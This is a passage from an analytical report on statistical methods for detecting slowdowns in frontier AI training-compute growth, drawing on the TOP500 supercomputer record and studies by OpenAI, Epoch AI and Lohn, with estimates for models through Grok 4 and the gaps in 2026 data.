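2. Divide the forecast error by its standard error, and add the result to a running total.
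3. Include the new model in the data, refit the trend and repeat.

When growth is steady, the total fluctuates around zero and is typically about √n from it after n forecasts. After a slowdown, it drifts downwards. The test signals a change if the total crosses one of two straight lines, which start at ±0.948√N for a 5% test and end three times as far from zero. N is the number of forecasts in the whole series, so the analyst must know when the series will end.

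Rerunning an ordinary test whenever new data arrive makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance for one. In the simplest case, an analyst tests whether an average is zero after each new batch of equal size. At the 5% level, this produces a false alarm in 8% of series by the second test, 14% by the fifth and 19% by the tenth. If the analyst keeps testing forever, a false alarm is practically certain.

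Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, addressed this with boundaries that keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5% however long the monitoring lasts. One such boundary for the running total is

±√(n × (7.78 + ln(n/m)))

where m is the number of forecasts before monitoring began and n is the number so far. The table applies it to the fall from 5x to 3x, with m = 30.

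| Years since the fall | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average running total | −2 | −5 | −10 | −15 | −20 | −26 |
| Boundary | −17 | −18 | −20 | −21 | −23 | −24 |

The average total takes about five and a half years to reach the boundary, whereas a single test on a date fixed in advance has 80% power after about three. Much of the delay comes from refitting, because the smaller models lower the forecast and the errors stop growing. If the analyst knew the old trend exactly and kept it fixed, the average total would reach the boundary after about three years.

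With so few models, it may be better to plan to test the data only a few times. Four yearly tests, each at the 1.25% significance level, keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

### Waiting for a record

Another sign of growth is how often a new model becomes the largest so far. If growth is steady, each new model has about the same chance of setting a record, so the gaps between records don't lengthen on average. The gaps lengthen if growth stops, as in the earlier example of a pause.

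A partial slowdown has a much smaller effect. These are the gaps in the running example, with six models a year:

| | Average gap | Gaps longer than a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5x, all models known | 4.6 months | 2% |
| Growth of 3x, all models known | 5.9 months | 7% |
| Growth of 5x, half the models known | 6.2 months | 3% |

A year without a record is about four times as likely if growth is 3x a year as if it is 5x. But analysts often start counting only because a wait already seems long, so they should consider how often long waits occur without a slowdown. Even if growth stays at 5x, there is about a 20% chance that a gap of more than a year begins at some point in a five-year period.

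The size of the last record also matters, because an unusually large one can take years to beat even if growth hasn't slowed. In 2002, Japan's Earth Simulator took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) reports that it was 5.0 times as fast as the previous year's leader. The speed of the top system grew 1.89x a year over the long run, and at that rate a fivefold increase takes about two and a half years. The Earth Simulator stayed first for about that long, or five lists (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2006), so the wait for a new record did not reflect a slowdown.

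New chips also arrive in generations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's V100 made up over 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, the A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 had passed 50% by July 2024. If developers attempted record training runs only when they had a new generation of chips, every 18 months, growth of 5x a year would come in 11-fold jumps, and a year without a record would be normal.

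Secrecy has a similar effect. In the table, hiding half the models at random lengthens the average gap slightly more than a fall to 3x does, and the effect is larger if developers mostly hide their biggest runs. Both problems apply to the current wait for a run known to be larger than xAI's Grok 4.

### Updating the odds

Instead of asking whether growth has slowed, yes or no, an analyst can assign probabilities to several growth rates and revise them with Bayes' rule:

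new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood

The likelihood is how probable the observation would be at each growth rate. Suppose a new model appears one year after the old fit ends, with twice the compute the trend gave for the end of the fit. At 5x growth per year, the forecast was five times that value, with a standard error of 0.33 OOM. The table covers two analysts who start with different opinions, and gives likelihoods relative to a perfect match between forecast and observation.

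| Growth since the fit ended | Likelihood | Analyst A before | A after | Analyst B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 0.49 | 60% | 47% | 20% | 13% |
| 3x | 0.87 | 30% | 42% | 60% | 69% |
| None | 0.66 | 10% | 11% | 20% | 18% |

For A at 5x, for example, the product is 0.60 × 0.49 = 0.29. The three products add up to 0.62, and 0.29 / 0.62 = 47%.

Both analysts now think 3x more likely than they did before, but A still thinks 5x is the most likely rate and B still thinks 5x is improbable. The model multiplied the odds of 3x against 5x by only 1.8, so their conclusions mostly reflect what they believed beforehand. If they instead kept their original opinions until the second year's six models were out, and the average was exactly on the 3x path, A would give 3x a probability of 66% and B would give it 92%.

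The analysts would become too confident if they treated all these models as independent and multiplied their likelihoods together, because the models share the error in the old trend. Until there are more models, information about chip orders and budgets may help settle the disagreement more than the next release would.

### How long it took to notice the TOP500 slowdown

The TOP500 list of supercomputers provides unusually good data on a real slowdown in growth. Since 1993, its editors have ranked systems by their measured speed on one benchmark, Linpack, which solves a large set of linear equations. Strohmaier and colleagues, who edit the list, found that the speed of the last system, No. 500, grew 1.91x a year until 2008 and 1.55x a year after that. On a logarithmic scale, the slope fell by 32%, as it would if growth slowed from 5x to 3x a year.

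We can check how soon we could have detected this with a forecast fixed in June 2008. TOP500's published highlights give six entry levels (the speed of the No. 500 system) from November 2004 to June 2008. All six are within 12% of a line that grows 1.9x a year. If we take that slope as known and the deviations as independent, the 90% prediction interval runs from 17% below the line to 20% above it. The next table extends the line and compares it with the entry levels in the highlights for 2009, 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2014, in trillions of FLOP/s.

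| List | Forecast | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 10.6 | 12.6 | +20% |
| June 2009 | 15.3 | 17.1 | +12% |
| June 2010 | 29.1 | 24.7 | −15% |
| November 2011 | 72.4 | 50.9 | −30% |
| June 2012 | 105 | 60.8 | −42% |
| June 2013 | 200 | 96.6 | −52% |
| June 2014 | 379 | 133.7 | −65% |

For a year after the break, the entry level was above the forecast. In June 2010 it was low but still inside the interval, and by November 2011 it was far outside it. So this simple method would have detected the break within three and a half years.

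The editors took longer to report a slowdown and didn't mention one in their highlights for November 2013. In June 2014, six years after the break, they wrote that No. 500 "now appears" to be on a different growth path, and in November 2014 they changed this to "now clearly".

Other signs had been confusing. In June 2011, TOP500 reported that systems were dropping off the list faster than average, which did not suggest a stagnant market. According to The Next Platform (2019), some people also blamed the low growth on the recession, an explanation that became implausible only when growth stayed low long after the recession had ended.

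Growth in the combined speed of all 500 systems, which depends mostly on the largest, didn't slow until June 2013, later than growth at the bottom of the list. The Next Platform reports that Erich Strohmaier attributes the delay to national laboratories with steady budgets, which saved for an extra year or two and then bought bigger machines. Growth at the frontier can therefore continue for years after the wider market has slowed.

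The cause took even longer to settle. In 2015 Strohmaier and colleagues found that growth in the number of processors per system had slowed from 1.29x a year to 1.07x, while speed per processor kept growing 1.45x a year. In *TOP500 Meanderings*, Feldman (2017) still saw no definitive cause. In 2019 Strohmaier called 2008 "a real clean break" and blamed the end of Dennard scaling, which had let chipmakers raise clock speeds without using more power as transistors shrank. He thought buyers bought less because they got less extra speed for their money. This fits the slower growth in processor numbers but is harder to reconcile with the steady growth in speed per processor.

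The top supercomputer reached a trillion FLOP/s in 1997 and a thousand times that in June 2008. *The TOP500 Project* (Meuer, 2008) projected another thousandfold increase, to an exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s), in 2019. Frontier, a US system, reached an exaflop in June 2022, according to *What is an exaflop?*. Growth since 2008 had averaged about 1.65x a year instead of the 1.87x that the forecast needed. But a single milestone eleven years away is a poor early warning of a slowdown, because nobody can be certain that it has been missed until the date arrives.

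Growth on the list has slowed again since then. The entry level rose from 1.32 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in November 2020 (TOP500, 2020) to 2.857 × 10¹⁵ in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026), an increase of only 14% a year. The latest list has 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

This time the likely reason is that growth has shifted to AI data centres, as the Top500 organisation says in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). Few of those data centres appear on the list, which depends on voluntary submissions. Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset from public sources and found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025, while companies' share of the total rose from 40% to 80%.

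## The slowdowns found in frontier compute from 2010 to 2024

Four studies between 2021 and 2024 reported that growth in frontier training compute had slowed, but their dates for the slowdown ranged from late 2015 to mid-2020. The studies used many of the same AI models as data. Growth probably did slow around 2018, but the most thorough study's estimates of the later rate range from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on the trend model and whether the data include two Go-playing systems.

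### A trend of 11.5x a year

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. The analysis covered 15 systems, including AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go in 2017 with 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

OpenAI aimed for compute estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. If the AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero estimates were both off by a factor of three, in opposite directions, growth between them would still have been between 8x and 18x a year. The choice of systems was a bigger weakness, because OpenAI picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time, and a few game-playing systems dominated the end of the chart.

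Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) warned that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added newer models to OpenAI's chart and concluded that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 (about 10x a year), but less than once between 2018 and 2021 (less than 1.3x a year). A model on the old trend would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

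Lohn and Musser (2022) looked at the same period in *AI and Compute* and wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. By their figures, GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days (each is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), while the trend line predicted 20,000, so GPT-3 was only about eight months behind the trend.

The two accounts differ so much because Lyzhov compared GPT-3 with the previous record, while Lohn and Musser compared it with a trend line. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If so, AlphaGo Zero used about 70 times as much compute as Lohn and Musser's trend line gave for its release date, and the record could hardly rise until the line reached that level.

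### One slowdown or two trends?

In a 2022 study of 123 models, an Epoch AI team led by Jaime Sevilla interpreted the trend differently. The team divided models released since late 2015 into two groups. Training compute for regular models had grown 4.3x a year since 2010, with no change in that rate around 2016. Training compute for large models, which started two to three orders of magnitude higher, had grown only 2.3x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.6x to 3.0x.

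The researchers picked the large models by eye and then set a threshold that reproduced their choice. Lowering the threshold to include 32 models instead of 20 changed the growth rate only a little. But they weren't confident that the large models were a separate category, and they warned that the slower growth might be noise.

They also fitted a single trend to all the models before and after December 2017, when DeepMind released AlphaZero, the last system in OpenAI's analysis:

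| Period | Models | Growth per year | Fitted compute at start and end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 9.5x | 10¹⁶ to 10²¹ |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 6.3x | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 10²³ |
| Whole period | 93 | 4.3x | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² |

OpenAI's result holds up reasonably well for its own period, even with twice as many models. Growth over the whole period was slower than in either part because the fitted line drops by a factor of 20 between the two parts. DeepMind's game-playing systems probably account for much of the drop, since they came out at the end of the first part and raised that end of the line. The 95% intervals for the two parts, 3.8x to 20x and 3.2x to 12x, overlap so much that these data can't show whether growth slowed after 2017.

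### The break around 2018

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) tested whether compute growth had slowed, using Epoch AI's data as of November 2023. He included every model with at least a tenth of the previous record's compute. (Epoch AI describes this filter as "within 10%" of the record, which could be misread as at least 90%.) A kinked line scored 32 points better than a straight one on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), and Lohn counts a gain of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. According to Epoch AI's summary of his result, the slowdown came after about 2017.

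Lohn also pointed out that the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because training compute can increase more over a longer gap. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, it still grew about 4.5x a year.

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated its 2022 analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. It compared four curves: a simple exponential, an exponential whose slope changes, an exponential that jumps and then follows a new slope, and a hyperbola. It chose the break dates using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with at least ten models on each side of a break.

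For notable models as a whole, no alternative clearly beat the simple exponential. The best kink was in December 2018 and pointed to faster growth, but its BIC was 6 points worse. The frontier, meaning the running top ten, gave a very different result. A single exponential had growth of 5.3x a year, but both models with a break fitted much better:

| AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | Trend model | BIC gain over simple exponential | Growth after the break (90% interval) | Best break date |
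|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Kink | 21 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) | January 2018 |
| Excluded | Jump and new slope | 19 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) | August 2018 |
| Included | Kink | 38 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) | January 2018 |
| Included | Jump and new slope | 44 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) | June 2018 |

The hyperbolic curve did worse than the simple exponential by more than 35 points in both cases. Epoch AI prefers the first row. For comparison, a single exponential fitted to the frontier models from 2010 to June 2020 gives growth of 6.9x a year. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the kink is October 2016 to August 2019, which it labels 80% in one place and 90% in another.

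The data can't distinguish a lasting fall in growth to 4.2x a year (a kink) from a one-time change in level followed by growth of 4.8x a year (a jump), even though a BIC gain of 21 looks decisive. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink beats the jump by less than 2 points, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale.

The kink also barely improves predictions. In cross-validation, it lowers the mean squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51.

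The tests also treat the models as independent. Epoch AI's chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁷ for the kink, equivalent to a test statistic of roughly 30. If six models a year had deviations with a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the statistic would fall to about 9, close to the cut-off of 8.7 that Andrews gives for a search over most of a series. The same caution applies to Lohn's calculation of a one in fifty million chance that the straight line is better.

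### What two outliers do

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero both date from 2017, near the middle of Epoch AI's series. Outliers in the middle have almost no effect on the slope of a single line, because they lift both halves about equally. A simple exponential fitted to Epoch AI's data gives growth of 5.3x a year with or without them. But a kinked line can bend towards the outliers, rising faster before them and more slowly afterwards.

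Two outliers can make steady growth look like a slowdown. Suppose compute grows exactly 5x a year for 12 years, with six models a year, except that two of the 72 models, both released half a year before the midpoint, are 25 times above the trend. A straight line fitted to this data still gives growth of 5.0x a year. But a line with one kink fits best when the kink falls on the date of the two outliers, and it shows growth slowing from 5.5x to 4.6x a year.

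Epoch AI's results follow this pattern. Including the two systems, both made by one company, lowers growth after the kink from 4.2x to 3.3x and nearly doubles the BIC gain. It also makes the kink's date look more certain, narrowing the interval from almost three years to 13 months (December 2016 to January 2018).

The effect was just as clear among record-setting models in the 2022 study. With the AlphaGo systems included, the doubling time from 2016 to 2022 was 8.5 months in the study's table and about a year in its text. Without them it was 7.5 months, close to the 7.2 months of 2009 to 2016, so the slowdown almost disappeared. Leaving out the two systems also raised the number of record-setters from seven to nine, because four models that had used less compute than those systems now counted as records.

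Leaving out two game-playing systems is reasonable, but it affects the answer. The case for a slowdown around 2018 is stronger because some evidence for it remains without them.

### Language models catching up

Epoch AI found a second break in compute growth among the ten largest language models. A single exponential fitted from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of 10x a year. Adding a kink in June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021) improves the BIC by 15 points and gives growth of 5.0x a year after that date (interval 3.1x to 7.3x). Growth before the kink must therefore have been above 10x a year.

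This break improves predictions more than the 2018 one does, cutting the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42. But a model with both a jump and a new slope fits about as well and puts growth after the break at 6.7x a year, so the new rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's current figure of 5x a year since 2020 covers the period after this break, and starting the series in 2017 would give a higher number.

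Epoch AI's explanation is that language models had caught up with the largest systems of other kinds. The timing fits, as GPT-3 came out in late May 2020 and, by Lyzhov's estimate, was the first model to pass AlphaGo Zero. The later growth rate also fits, since 5.0x is close to the 4.2x for the frontier as a whole. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because once language models made up most of the frontier, the two series contained many of the same models and could hardly have grown at very different rates.

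Catching up can't explain the 2018 break, because that series already included the largest models of every kind. Fast-growing language models would have raised the series' growth rate as they entered the top ten.

### Did spare computing capacity run out?

Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed in 2018 because developers could no longer scale up just by using more of the computing power already available. Early deep-learning experiments had used little of it, but runs above roughly 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI says it isn't confident in this explanation.

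OpenAI's hardware figures support the first half. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two chips, each rated at about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s. Neural Architecture Search, a later experiment that trained thousands of networks to find a good design, ran for 28 days on 800 chips, each rated at 4.2 trillion FLOP/s. It used over 5,000 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, 70% of the increase came from using more chips, 19% from running them longer and only 11% from faster chips.

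The threshold is also plausible. At OpenAI's assumed utilisation of 33%, those 800 chips would have needed about 104 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so a much larger training run would have required a bigger cluster. But Epoch AI proposed the threshold after it had seen the bend, so the agreement between them is weak evidence.

OpenAI's analysis also contains evidence against the explanation. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and that most neural-network computing still went to running trained models. Companies could therefore have moved far more chips to training. If capacity limited growth, the scarce resource was probably large groups of chips that could work as a single machine. According to Lohn and Musser, by 2020 GPT-3 needed what was effectively one of the world's five largest supercomputers.

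If adding chips became harder, developers should have relied more on longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of compute growth since 2018 to training time, compared with 19% between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search. The increase is consistent with that prediction, although the 19% figure comes from only two experiments.

The other proposed causes are harder to judge:

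- **The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022.** Epoch AI listed this in its 2022 study, but it began after August 2019, the latest date in the interval for the kink.
- **Hardware prices.** Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, offered only 5% more 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar than the V100 from 2017. Developers would have needed faster budget growth to keep up the old pace. However, lower-precision formats had made training two to three times faster since 2017, so the effective price did fall.
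- **Budgets.** Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of a final training run grew about 0.5 OOM a year, or 3.2x, from 2009 to 2022. One average for the whole period can't show whether spending growth slowed in 2018.
- **Diminishing returns.** Lohn estimates that raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million increases the success rate on a set of programming problems from 64% to 74%. Returns like these shrink gradually, so they don't explain a break at a particular date.
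- **Secrecy.** Companies may have trained large models without publishing them. This would make growth look slower than it was, but there is no way to check it with the published data.

### What each trend predicted after GPT-3

Another test of a growth rate is how well it predicts the compute of later models. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projected the compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, assuming growth of 4x and 5x a year. The table shows these projections, along with ones for three other rates, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

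| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | March 2023 (GPT-4) | December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5x | OpenAI, 2018 | 27 | 170 |
| 6.9x | Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 7 | 27 |
| 5x | Epoch AI, 2024 | 3 | 8 |
| 4x | Epoch AI, 2024 | 1 | 4 |
| 2.3x | Large models in the 2022 study | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| | **Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute** | **2** | **5** |

The growth rate from 2018 proved far too high, and the one from 2022 far too low. For Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's 2018 trend gives 34 times the estimated compute, while the slower 2022 trend for large models gives about a ninth of the estimate. A forecast made in 2022 that assumed growth would continue at 2.3x would have missed most of the growth of the next two years.

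The 6.9x trend overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of three and Gemini Ultra's by more than five, which is modest evidence of a slowdown from the pace of the 2010s. The evidence is only modest because the projections all start from a single model and GPT-4's compute is uncertain. Lohn put it between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on a reported training cost of $100 million, and at the top of that range the overestimate is less than a factor of two. The close match at 4x and 5x is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI derived those rates from data that included both models.

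The newest data available in May 2024 were too uncertain to show whether growth had slowed. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models had grown 4.4x a year since February 2022, but the 90% interval was 1.5x to 11.8x, which includes every growth rate in the table. On a logarithmic scale, that interval is nearly seven times as wide as the interval of 3.6x to 4.9x for frontier models since 2018.

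Most of this difference comes from the length of the two periods. By the earlier formula for the standard error, a slope estimated from 6.3 years of data is about 4.7 times as precise as one estimated from 2.25 years, all else being equal. Notable models are also more scattered around their trend than frontier models, which makes the short period even less informative.

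## Training compute since 2024

When Epoch AI reviewed the trend in May 2024, the largest model with a training compute estimate was Google's Gemini Ultra. The largest training run known today used ten times as much compute, but it dates from July 2025. Hardly any of the largest models released since then have a published compute estimate. We can therefore calculate a rough growth rate up to mid-2025, but the evidence after that is mostly indirect.

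### The largest known runs

These estimates come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, except the Grok 4 figure, which comes from Epoch AI's summary of its main findings.

| Model | Developer | Release | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Main evidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | Chips and training time | Low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 | Hardware and benchmark scores | Low |
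| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 46 | Hardware, training time and company statements | High |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 | Benchmark scores | Low |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 15 (range 5 to 20) | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About 50 | Grok 3's resources, scaled up | "Significant uncertainty" |

The summary that lists Grok 4 as the largest known run may be slightly out of date, because the data centre it lists as the largest is older than the one on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard. But the dashboard doesn't mention a larger run.

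Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train. Epoch started from what is known about Grok 3 and used xAI's often vague public statements to judge how much the company had scaled up. At an H100's peak speed in 16-bit format, those hours could supply at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require 57% utilisation, above the usual 30–50%. Much of Grok 4's training may also have been reinforcement learning, for which utilisation is usually lower. At 30–50%, the total would be 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some training in 8-bit format could explain the difference, but the Grok 4 figure could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

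GPT-4.5's training compute is even harder to estimate. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. With an error of up to a factor of five, GPT-4.5's training compute could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The true value is probably in the upper part of that range. The estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is only 1.7 times the one for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, yet OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. The notes also quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train the model across several clusters. If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the target was about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, in a note to its article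 on GPT-5, expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4. At the same price per operation, that would mean 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

### Growth from one model to another

From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.32 years:

growth factor = 25^(1/2.32) = 4.0x a year

Growth was 3.0x a year if the Grok 4 estimate is twice the true value, and 5.4x a year if it is half the true value. The next table shows the same calculation for other pairs of models.

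| From | To | Years | Growth per year | If the later estimate is off by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 5.1 | 4.3x | 3.7x to 4.9x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 4 | 2.3 | 4.0x | 3.0x to 5.4x |
| Gemini Ultra | Grok 4 | 1.6 | 4.3x | 2.8x to 6.6x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3 | 1.9 | 5.1x | 3.5x to 7.3x |
| GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.2 | 2.5x | 1.8x to 3.4x |

From GPT-4 to Grok 3, released in February 2025, training compute grew 5.1x a year, in line with the trend. Extending the series to Grok 4, released five months later, lowers the rate to 4.0x a year because Grok 4 used only an estimated 9% more compute than Grok 3. That difference is much smaller than the likely error in either estimate. If the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are each off by a factor of two, in opposite directions, growth between them could be as low as 2.2x or as high as 7.3x a year.

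The last row shows how much the result depends on xAI, which trained both of the largest known models. Without them, the largest model in the table is Claude Opus 4, and growth since GPT-4 drops to 2.5x a year. GPT-4.5 could raise that rate, but its training compute is uncertain. OpenAI's growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was 1.8x a year if GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.2x if it used 2 × 10²⁶, and 4.6x if it used 4 × 10²⁶. So we can't tell whether the rest of the industry kept up with the trend or only xAI did.

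### Why GPT-5 used less compute

According to Epoch AI, each whole-numbered GPT model had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI researcher Josh You said that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, half of what the pattern implied, would have tied up about half of those chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

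OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, which made additional post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer cuts pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and still spends $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI cautions that the saving is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

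Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't have time to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning at that scale would have required many more experiments and a lot of high-quality training tasks. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could, and released that model as GPT-5 in August 2025. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside the company.

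The saving in compute should also be temporary. If reasoning training keeps growing about tenfold every four months, post-training in the example above will use as much compute as pretraining after four months and ten times as much after eight. After that, total training compute would grow almost as fast as post-training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 and that growth would return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long".

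GPT-5's effect on the measured trend depends on which models are included. It can't change the running maximum, because it didn't set a record. It may not count towards the running top five either, because it could have used less compute than the fifth-largest model at the time, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But in a series of OpenAI's flagship models, it would appear as a fall in training compute.

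### What to expect by December 2026

If we start from Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, different growth rates imply the following records, in units of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Growth per year | July 2026 | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.5 | 4.9 | 24 |
| 4x | 2.0 | 3.6 | 14 |
| 3x | 1.5 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By December 2026, the projections for 5x and 3x differ by a factor of two, or 0.31 OOM, which is about one standard deviation of a single "Confident" estimate. If Epoch AI published such an estimate that month and it fell exactly on the 3x path, it would favour 3x over 5x by only 1.7 to 1, even ignoring all other sources of error. An error in the Grok 4 figure would make this worse, because it would shift every projection in the table up or down together.

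The estimate would be more useful for ruling out a complete stop. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, and ordinary estimation errors are too small to account for that difference. Growth of 5x a year would be easier to distinguish from 3x in December 2027, when the two projections differ by a factor of 3.4.

### The missing estimates for 2026

There is no estimate yet of GPT-6's training compute, so the prediction that it would use more compute than GPT-4.5 remains untested. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page lists ten analyses from mid-September to mid-November 2026. One compares the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but none gives the training compute of a 2026 model.

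Secrecy is only part of the reason that training compute figures are missing for some leading models. When developers don't disclose enough detail, the best fallback has been to estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which nearly all leading models have now become, because they also use extra compute when answering questions, and their scores may relate differently to training compute. Of the 33 models Epoch lists above 10²⁵ FLOP, eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

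Online commentators have guessed that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, took about 10²⁷ FLOP. But people make such guesses by taking the company's supply of chips and assuming that it devoted a normal share of them to the training run, so we can't use the guesses to check whether training runs are growing as fast as that supply.

Outsiders can't infer compute from better performance either, as GPT-5 showed. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, according to its dashboard, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Scores can rise faster like this without faster growth in compute. METR, an independent evaluator, examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as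 before October 2025, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, according to a summary by Globaia. If METR is right, compute growth at Anthropic has either stayed the same or slowed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusions.

Data centre capacity roughly indicates how large a training run could be. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could perform over 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double this by the end of 2026. At 20 runs a month, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about five weeks. At 40, a three-month run would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the 3x projection for December 2026, and reaching the 5x projection would take almost six months. Larger runs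 are possible in the same time, because both rates are minimums and a developer can train across several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 12% (90% interval 6% to 24%) of research and development compute at the Chinese company MiniMax, excluding its video models, and a similar share at OpenAI. A company could therefore make its final runs several times larger without buying more chips, or buy many more chips without making the runs larger.

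A new model may also reuse an earlier pretraining run. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* suggests, as a guess, that Anthropic built Claude Opus 4.8 on the pretraining run of Opus 4, released in May 2025. If this is correct, much of the progress between the two models came from post-training, and counting new model names would overstate the number of large pretraining runs.

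Secrecy also makes an earlier forecast hard to check. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 if existing trends continued, including 4.6x annual growth in the compute used for the largest run. It projected about 10 if investment levelled off once clusters under construction were complete, and about 80 if investment boomed. These forecasts are far enough apart for a count to distinguish them even if many compute estimates were wrong by a factor of two. But nobody can count models whose compute is unknown, so a low count could reflect missing estimates.

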